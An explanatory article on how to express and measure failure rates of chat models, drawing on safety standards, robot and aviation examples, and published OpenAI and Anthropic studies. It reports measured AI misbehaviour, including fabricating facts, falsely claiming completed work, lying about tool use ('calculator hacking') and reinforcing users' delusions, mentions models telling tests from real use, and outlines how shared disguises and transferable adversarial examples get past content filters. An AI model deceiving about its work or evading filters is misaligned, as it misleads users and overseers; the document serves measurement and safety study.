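The conversion is less clear in the other direction, because an hour can mean two things for software that runs in many copies. A *service hour* is an hour in which the whole service runs, and an *instance hour* is an hour in which one copy of the model runs. A service with a million copies accumulates a million instance hours in every service hour. (The million is an assumed round number.) The same target of 10⁻⁸ per hour then has very different consequences:

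| Meaning of "10⁻⁸ failures per hour" | Failures a year | Failure probability per message |
|---|---|---|
| Per instance hour, with a million copies | 88 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Per service hour | 0.000088 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

Under the first reading, the service has a failure about every four days, and under the second, about every 11,000 years. A carmaker's limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour matches the first reading because it applies to each vehicle's operating hours. If a supplier applied that limit to a chat model without specifying the kind of hour, the permitted failure rate would be ambiguous by a factor of a million.

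Another weakness of the rate per instance hour is that it depends on how the operator spreads the work. If two million copies shared the same messages, each would handle half as many per hour. The failure rate per instance hour would halve, but users would see just as many failures.

Spreadsheets typically store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so they round 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1. With a target that low, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives a zero chance of failure for any number of messages. Using 1 − e^(−np) avoids this rounding.

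### From failure to harm

Many failures hurt nobody. An hourly rate of dangerous failures, which is what PFH measures, therefore needs a third factor:

PFH = demands per hour × P(failure) × P(harm given failure).

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a robot arm that works near a person. Cameras track the person's joints, and a learned model predicts a region that each joint should stay within over the next few moments. A safety check allows the robot to move only if its planned path does not overlap any of these regions. The check runs every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour.

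A prediction fails if any joint leaves its region. Thumm and colleagues put the probability at 1.3%, which would mean 11,700 failed predictions an hour, or more than three a second. A failed prediction becomes dangerous only if the robot touches the person during a movement that the check has passed as safe. The researchers replayed the failed predictions in a simulation, placing the person at random positions around the robot, and counted four dangerous cases in 265 billion placements.

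Four in 265 billion is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Because four cases are few, the researchers used a cautious upper limit, which works out at about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per failed prediction. The three factors then give

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

This figure is just inside the range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, which designers of such robots commonly aim for under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. The paper describes the figure as necessary but not sufficient for that level, which also requires safeguards such as protection against software faults.

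The third factor depends on the workplace as well as the model. In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the person stood there for the whole hour and the danger grew in proportion, the rate would be about 26 times higher, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The design would then miss its target by a wide margin, even though its predictions were no worse.

For a chat service, too, a near-certain failure does not make harm near-certain. Suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and one failure in 1,000 leads to an injury. The service will almost certainly fail during the year, with about 912 failures expected. The probability of an injury is 10⁻¹² per message, so the table gives a yearly chance of about 60% for at least one. If only one failure in 100,000 led to an injury, the yearly chance would be 0.9%. But a low third factor does not always offer enough protection. With p = 10⁻⁶ and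 one injury per 1,000 failures, the service would cause an average of 2.5 injuries a day.

Thumm and colleagues could estimate their third factor because a simulation can show whether a robot arm touches a person. This factor is much harder to estimate for chat models. Whether a wrong medicine dose injures someone depends on whether the user believes it, acts on it and has a pharmacist who notices the error, and most of this happens after the conversation ends. If an operator multiplies a measured failure rate by a guessed probability of harm, the result is no more reliable than the guess.

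The third factor also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. Broadwater sorted the answers of Gemma 3N and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, into categories and then applied three definitions of failure, each broader than the one before:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also answers that should have been refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 |
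| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Depending on how failure is defined, Gemma 3N fails about 4, 11 or 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Under the broadest definition, most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures are gibberish, which is useless but unlikely to injure anyone. A probability of harm estimated for one definition therefore can't be combined with a failure rate measured under another.

Grading errors by severity avoids the need for a single definition of failure. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a language model to judge severity and reports how many errors per million queries reach each of six thresholds on a severity scale. For Mistral-Small-24B, the rate is 146,037 per million at the lowest threshold, 3,501 at the threshold the paper uses for catastrophic errors, and 750 at the next one up. It is zero at the highest threshold, but this is based on only about 4,000 answers, so the true rate could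 still be several hundred per million.

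## Which measure suits a chat service?

Counting every message as a demand keeps the arithmetic simple. It also fits the broad sense of "demand" that software testers use, because the model has to respond to each message and can do so well or badly. IEC 61508 uses the word more narrowly, for an occasion when a protective function has to step in, and most messages to a chat service are not demands in that sense.

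When an alarm sounds in a reactor, the safety system has to remove a danger that already exists. But when someone asks a chat model how much of a medicine to take, there is usually no danger until the model creates one by giving the wrong dose.

### Creating a hazard and guarding against one

Chat services also contain protection. The model may refuse a dangerous request, and a separate program called a *content filter* may block the request or the draft answer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes a similar division in a car. A mission layer monitors the road, plans the route and steers, while a protection layer detects when the car must brake or stop. In a chat service, writing answers is part of the mission layer and filtering is part of the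 protection layer.

Refusals fit this division less well, because the same model decides whether to refuse and writes the answer. A prompt that confuses the model can therefore both remove the protection and produce the hazard. A separate filter might fail on different requests than the model does.

The answers themselves are closest to the IEC 61508 category of continuous operation, since a bad answer can do harm without any further event. The per-demand column of the SIL table therefore doesn't apply to them. Failure probability per message is still a sensible measure of reliability, because a chat model does nothing between messages and its answers are easy to count.

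The model also affects how often the filter has to act. TR 5469 has a category, usage level C, for AI that is outside a safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often that function has to act. If a new model version drafts dangerous answers twice as often, a filter that checks answers will let through twice as many, even with the same miss rate.

### A filter with 25,000 demands a day

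Suppose that 1 message in 100,000 is a dangerous request and that the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of those. With 2.5 billion messages a day, the filter faces 25,000 dangerous requests a day and misses 25 of them, or 9,125 a year. The same performance looks very different depending on what the misses are divided by:

| Exposure | Misses |
|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 1 in 1,000 |
| All messages | 1 in 100 million |
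| Service hours | about 1 per hour |
| Instance hours, with a million copies | about 10⁻⁶ per hour |

The filter has to act about 9 million times a year, so its failures should be judged by the hourly column. The column for rarely used protection, where an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would qualify for SIL 2, covers only functions that act no more than once a year. In the hourly column, even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If failures are counted per service hour, the filter fails about 100,000 times too often for SIL 1, and it would have to miss no more than about 1 dangerous request in 100 million to qualify. If they are counted per instance hour, it is already just inside SIL 1.

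The failure probability of a protective function should be calculated over the requests that it ought to stop. The figure for all messages is the lowest and least informative, mainly because almost every message is harmless and needs no protection. Even a filter that was switched off would fail on only 1 message in 100,000.

A miss rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, since an operator can always reduce misses by blocking more messages. If this filter wrongly blocked 1 in 1,000 harmless messages, it would block about 2.5 million of them a day. These nuisance failures are best measured per harmless message.

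The model may still refuse a dangerous request that the filter misses. If it refused 99% of these requests, the service would give one harmful answer about every four days. The 99% has to come from tests on requests that got past the filter. They are probably better disguised than most, so the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests in general may overstate how often it refuses these.

### Attackers change the profile

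The 25 daily misses are an average over the dangerous requests that users happen to send. Suppose the filter catches every dangerous request except those written in one unusual disguise, and 1 dangerous request in 1,000 uses it. The miss rate is then 1 in 1,000. If someone posts the disguise on a forum and a tenth of dangerous requests start to use it, the filter will miss 2,500 requests a day. This increase comes entirely from the change in the operational profile, since the filter's code and the total number of dangerous requests stay the same.

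If the filter's misses were random, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 700 attempts. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, repeating a blocked request is useless, but the attacker can keep rewording it. The operator may notice hundreds of blocked requests from one account and suspend it, so the risk depends on account monitoring as well as the filter's miss rate.

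The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a model go wrong, generally carry over well between different model designs. An attacker can therefore develop them on a freely available model, where no operator is watching, and then try them on a commercial service.

Zhao concludes that a security claim needs adversarial testing and reasoning about the worst case, not just a low average failure probability. For a filter, that could mean reporting how often the best known attack succeeds and how many attempts it takes, separately from the miss rate in ordinary use. How much this matters depends on who would be hurt. TR 5469 accepts that developers may sometimes leave out protection against attacks if the only possible victims are the attackers. Someone who tricks a chat model into insulting them is the only victim, but someone who extracts instructions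 for a poison could harm others.

### Reliability for a stated group of users

Ordinary users differ too, and Zhao's main argument is that a reliability figure therefore needs a specified group of users and conditions of use. A benchmark score describes how a model does on selected tasks, whereas a reliability claim predicts how often it will fail these users.

Zhao compares testing a model to find and correct its weaknesses with driving practice, and measuring how it will perform in ordinary use with a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to know how the learner will drive on ordinary roads. Many benchmarks resemble driving practice, since their designers chose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses. A model's error rate on them can be much higher than users would experience, or lower if users need something the benchmark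 leaves out.

Zhao lists ten matters for an assessor to settle before a figure means anything:

| Consideration | What to settle for a chat service |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which probability or rate, and how low must it be? |
| Unit | One response, task, conversation or hour? |
| Failure and severity | Does an awkward phrase count, or only harmful advice? |
| Grader | Who or what judges the answers, and with what errors? |
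| Random process | Does the risk stay constant or change during a conversation? |
| Dependence | Which results share a user, a document or a server fault? |
| Operational profile | What do these users ask for, and how often? |
| Local robustness | Does a harmless change of wording alter the result? |
| Uncertainty | How far above the measured rate could the true rate be? |
| Version | Which changes to the service require a new assessment? |

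Several of these can change a result substantially. On wording, Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That range doesn't measure how often real users would write in a bad format, so an assessor also needs to know how users write their prompts.

The definition of failure also matters. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human participants overlooked. Whether such a model counts as more reliable depends on whether "I don't know" is a failure, and its measured failure rate depends on whether the graders notice the mistakes.

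Dependence between results from the same conversation reduces the amount of evidence in a test. If a test has 2,000 responses, ten from each of 200 conversations, and the results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the standard formula for clustered samples divides 2,000 by 1 + 9 × 0.3. This leaves the equivalent of about 540 independent responses. An assessor who treated all 2,000 as independent would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

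The effect of users' mix of tasks is easiest to see over several tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure. Changing only the assumed mix of reading questions raises GPT-4o's error rate from 12.7% to 41.2%, which cuts its chance of answering ten in a row correctly from about 26% to 0.5%. These mixes are illustrative, and real users' mixes are difficult to measure because privacy rules limit what an assessor can see and some groups of users are small. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore let an assessor enter a range of prior beliefs and get a range of results instead of a single figure.

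### A billing assistant that fails its test

Zhao's main example is an imaginary customer-support model that reads a customer's account and answers questions about bills. Each demand is a whole conversation about a billing dispute. It ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, the model passes the case on, the customer gives up or the conversation reaches a preset limit. A failure of severity 3 or higher might be materially wrong advice, the disclosure of private account details or a false report that the dispute has been resolved.

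The operator will accept the service only if it can be 95% confident that such failures occur in less than 2.5% of conversations. In the example, the estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%, so the operator does not accept the service. The evidence is too weak to rule out a true rate above 2.5%, though it doesn't prove that the rate is that high.

About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would produce figures like these. If the operator ran about 1,400 conversations and found 25 failures, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the bound would fall just below 2.5% and the service would pass. Testing against a much lower limit would require far more conversations.

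The 2.5% limit is hypothetical, and Zhao offers the ten considerations as a research agenda that nobody has yet tested as a whole. The claim is still much more useful than calling the model "98.2% reliable", because another assessor could repeat the test and check the result. The claim covers only one version of the service, which includes the model, instructions, filters and source documents. If the operator changes any of these, the old result may no longer apply.

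### Response, conversation, task, token or hour?

The failure probability per response is useful for comparing models because testers can give two models the same prompts and grade the answers, and the result doesn't depend on how popular each model is. The comparison is less fair when the models need different numbers of responses for the same task. Suppose one model handles a billing dispute in two responses and fails in 2% of disputes, while another takes eight responses and fails in 4%. If each failed dispute contains one bad response, the second model fails on only 0.5% of responses, compared with 1% for the first, even though it is twice as likely to fail a customer.

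When a job takes several messages, the task is a better unit than the query. A conversation can serve as the unit if it normally contains one task. But someone who asks about a bill, a recipe and a rash in the same conversation has brought three tasks, which may differ greatly in difficulty and in the harm a mistake could do.

Developers can also count failures per *token*, the word fragment that a model produces at each step. This adjusts for length, since a long answer has more room for mistakes than a short one. But users can't usually judge a single token as right or wrong, and padding answers to twice the length could halve a model's failure rate per token. The rate is therefore a poor basis for a promise to users, though it may help engineers study how errors build up in long texts.

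Personal risk depends on how much a person uses the service. At one dangerous failure per million messages, the average user in the running example, who sends about 1,300 messages a year, has a 0.13% chance of encountering one in a year. Someone who sends 100 messages a day has a 3.6% chance. Risk can also be much higher for some groups. If all the failures fell on the 1% of users who write in a poorly supported language, and each sent the average number of messages, each would have about a 12% chance. The overall rate per message would not show this, so a claim about personal risk should give the chance per user per year for each important group.

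The failure rate per service hour is mostly useful to the people who run the service, because it shows how many incidents a response team has to handle. Outages are also naturally measured in time. An hourly rate is less useful for individual users of a chat model, because one person may send two messages in an hour and another may send fifty. Time matters more for agents, which keep working between messages.

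For society, the most informative measure is the number of failures per year at each level of severity. If a service doubles its traffic and reduces its failure probability per message by a third, each message is safer, but the service causes a third more failures. A regulator who saw only the rate per message would conclude that the harm was shrinking.

A chat service needs more than one figure. A failure probability per task, for a stated group of users, is the best starting point, because an operator can multiply it by the number of tasks per user or per year to get the expected failures for a person or for society. Converting a yearly total back is harder, because 9,000 failures could come from a reliable model with heavy traffic or an unreliable one with light traffic.

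### Safety integrity levels for learned models

None of this gives a learned filter a safety integrity level (SIL). TR 5469 contains no separate SIL table for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text states that a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI, so a learned component has to meet the same target even though it is hard to verify.

The technical report instead asks whether developers have suitable methods for showing that the target has been met. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

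- **Class I:** existing safety standards are sufficient.
- **Class II:** existing standards leave gaps, but developers can fill them with additional methods, such as extra testing.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. Two worked examples, a network that recognises pedestrians from a car and one that measures distances for a warehouse robot, are in Class II. A general chat filter is harder to place because nobody can list every dangerous request in advance, whereas the robot's designers can describe the warehouse. TR 5469 treats vague specifications as a serious obstacle to showing that a system is safe. A chat filter would probably be in Class III unless its developers restricted it to a narrow, well-defined hazard.

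Statistical testing can provide part of the evidence. According to TR 5469, it gives no hard upper limit on the error rate, but it can give a confidence interval on the maximum error for a stated distribution of inputs, if the test data are similar enough to the inputs the system receives in service. This is close to Zhao's position and has the same weakness when attackers change the distribution. The report also defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so a filter that stops a chat model from revealing private data would protect against something these levels were not designed to cover.

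TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers guidance and sets no requirements. It was still listed as current in August 2026, but ISO/IEC is preparing a successor in several parts, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 of the successor as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The IEC is also revising IEC 61508. A draft of the new Part 1 clarifies how AI fits into the standard's scope and distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the *systematic capability* that a component has achieved, meaning the confidence that its design is sufficiently free of faults.

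### From a system target to a model's error rate

Because the target applies to the whole system, a single model can have a high error rate and still be acceptable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example from aviation. A neural network checks images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft for "no entry" signs so that the system can warn the pilots. The pilots are the main protection, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Dividing this limit among the possible causes and allowing for two signs per flight gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

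The detector has twelve images in which to find a sign, and it confirms the sign if the network sees it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image carries an independent probability p of a miss, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. The result reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that value, the detector would miss about 1 sign in 20,000, although the network misses 1 image in 10.

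Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in all twelve images or in none, the detector would miss 1 sign in 10, 2,000 times as many as the formula gives. Pai responds that the formula serves only to set requirements, and that engineers must test the finished detector on realistic, dependent images. Meeting the limit per image is therefore not enough, and the limit per taxi operation needs its own test.

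A chat operator could work backwards in the same way. Suppose it would tolerate 12 harmful answers a year from the 9.1 million dangerous requests in the filter example. The filter and the model's refusals together can then let through at most about 1 in 760,000 of those requests. If the model refuses 99% of whatever the filter misses, the filter can miss up to 1 in 7,600. If the same disguises tend to fool both, and the model refuses only half of what the filter misses, the filter can miss at most 1 in 380,000.

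## How often do chat models fail in real use?

Operators who work backwards from a target still have to find out how often the model fails on their own users' messages. Tests built from difficult prompts can't measure this, but OpenAI and Anthropic published rates from real conversations in 2025 and 2026. These rates are shares of responses, conversations or weekly users, and several count people in distress rather than bad answers.

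### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), which estimates a new model's failure rates before its release. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to the previous model, cut off each conversation after the sampled message, and have the new model write the next response. If 200 of 100,000 responses misstate what a tool returned, the forecast rate for that failure is 200 per 100,000.

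A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine mostly cover deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. For these, the grader also reads the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The researchers fix the grading instructions in advance and later apply them to live conversations with the released model, so that the forecast and the result use the same definition of failure.

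The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the researchers could replay conversations from a predecessor, which gave three sets of 20 forecasts.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made blind. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls them "pre-registered", but only the first set, registered on 6 March 2026, preceded the model's release. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

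Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

### How close were the forecasts?

The table shows nine of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

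| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
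| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Over all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios and so suits rates that differ a hundredfold. The simulation therefore distinguished common failures from rare ones well. The correlation is a weaker measure of accuracy, since it would be perfect even if every forecast were half the true rate. The median error in OpenAI's announcement is a better measure, with half of the forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the live rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories.

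Williams and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among harmful-content categories whose live rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%). The Decoder's news report *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* repeats both percentages without mentioning that they come from only 13 cases.

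Three of the usual test's six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation is probably better at predicting the direction of a change, since the usual test didn't beat it on any of the 13 large changes, but by how much is uncertain.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the much simpler forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. The researchers compared the two using a score that measures how improbable the live counts would be if a forecast were true. By that score, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, so no evidence of an improvement). Common failures dominate the average. The simulation's largest gain was on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold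 rise, and its largest losses were on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI emphasises the large changes because they matter most for deciding whether to release a model. However, a forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and developers don't know beforehand which ones those will be. The old rate is a good default, and the simulation is most useful as a warning that a rate may be about to change.

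### Why the calculator forecast was 21 times too low

*Calculator hacking* is OpenAI's name for a model using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found it, so the method could have revealed the behaviour before users encountered it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. In 700,000 responses, the predicted rate would give about 12 cases and the live rate about 246.

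This error could have arisen because users asked for different things after the release, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the live service accurately. To separate these explanations, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. The model and the users' messages were unchanged, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

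Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was that they generated responses with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem because they depend on things outside the conversation, such as web pages and files, which change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

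For coding work, the researchers therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' replies for about 120,000 internal sessions. A third model had to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool replies. OpenAI used a similar simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks when it assessed GPT-6 Astra.

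### How rare a failure can the method detect?

OpenAI has published two lower limits on the failure rates it can measure. In its announcement, OpenAI gives the lowest measurable frequency as 1 in 200,000 messages (0.0005%). Williams and colleagues preregistered a threshold nearly six times higher, at about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000 responses.

The higher figure is for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour in live traffic. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 responses. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of fewer than ten appearances is 0.5%. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kinds. The audit's sensitivity is largely assumed, because the researchers could test it on only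 one new behaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common.

The lower figure makes sense for a *known* kind of failure, which a grader can look for directly. OpenAI doesn't derive the figure, but it equals one expected case in a sample of 200,000, the number of GPT-5.2 conversations available for simulating GPT-5.4. Even at that rate, a sample of this size has a 37% chance of containing no cases. In the running example, a failure at this rate would occur 12,500 times a day. Estimating the rates of rarer failures requires methods other than random sampling.

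### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons.

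*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and live rates. Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could easily mean a true rate of 1 or 100 per 100,000. The forecasts are good enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a failure rate is below a numerical limit.

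The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, which left little room for long tasks with tools. Grading without the chain of thought, as an outsider would have to, made less difference, raising the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

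### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains rates that look similar but measure something else:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the condition of users and would be the same even if the model had answered every one of them well. The two suicide figures also have different definitions. The share of users counts only those who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes those with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

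The Decoder multiplied the share of weekly users showing each sign by 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent. *ChatGPT*, a report on the same announcement by the German outlet heise online, wrongly gave the 0.15% for suicidal intent as a share of weekly conversations and arrived at 1.2 million conversations. A share of users can't be read as a share of conversations, because one person can have several such conversations in a week, along with many others about something else.

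Adding the three user shares to get 0.37% would count some people twice, since OpenAI notes the groups overlap. Multiplying a weekly share by 52 would count the same person again for each week the signs persisted. The rates are also low enough for grading errors to matter. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 ordinary message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user had any symptoms. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases.

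OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but doesn't give the rate before or after. It reports that the updated model met the guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate can't be combined with the 0.05% of messages to estimate the number of poor responses in real use.

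Dividing a rate from one study by a rate from another can also mislead. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 responses, and a separate study found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 10 of every 100,000 messages. This doesn't mean the model mishandles half of these messages, because the two rates come from different models and months, and a response can reinforce a paranoid belief in someone who shows no sign of an emergency.

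### Conversations that could disempower users

Anthropic's main study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), counts whole conversations. Claude models rated 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The study defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own or their actions less consistent with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for such effects.

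Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when the model confirms a delusion or makes up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts severe potential at 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The rate for beliefs mainly measures the model's behaviour. The other two depend at least as much on the user, because a conversation counts as severe when the user systematically hands moral judgments or decisions to the model. Severe vulnerability, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, describes only the user's condition.

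Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had really happened, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the model had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a model's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

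Futurism, a news site, reported that 1 in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but that is the rate of conversations with severe potential for it. About 1 in 2,100 showed signs of actual distortion. The ratio of these rates isn't the chance that a severe case does harm, because the researchers also looked for actual distortion in conversations with only moderate potential. For actions, actual distortion was even slightly more common than severe potential.

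The rate also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. This estimate holds only if its users discuss the same mix of subjects as Claude's. A companionship app could have a much higher rate with the same model.

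User complaints would be a poor substitute for this kind of grading. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average.

### From a sample to a whole service

Each published rate can be multiplied only by a count in the same unit and from similar traffic:

| Published rate | Can be multiplied by | Should not be multiplied by |
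|---|---|---|
| Harassment by GPT-5.4: 63.4 per 100,000 responses | Responses in traffic like OpenAI's sample | Users or conversations |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent: 0.15% of weekly users | Users active in a given week | Messages, conversations or weeks |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent: 0.05% of messages | ChatGPT messages from the same period | Error rates from difficult tests |
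| Severe potential to distort beliefs: 0.076% of conversations | Consumer conversations on Claude.ai | Messages |

Counting messages instead of conversations can change the estimate severalfold. Applying Anthropic's 0.076% to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages would give 1.9 million cases a day. If conversations averaged five messages, the same rate would give 380,000 cases across 500 million conversations. Neither estimate accounts for differences between Claude's users and ChatGPT's.

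OpenAI's harassment rate has the right unit for the running example, and multiplying it by 2.5 billion gives about 1.6 million responses a day. This figure is an extrapolation, because the sample covers only the Thinking models, which reason before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also excludes business accounts, employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. If the sample represented half of all messages, and the failure rate in the other half were between zero and three times as high, the daily total would be between 0.8 million and 3.2 million.

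Failure rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of that model's responses might break the harassment policy. This forecast covers only the model, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in the live service, where other safeguards also affect how many bad responses reach users. OpenAI also warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

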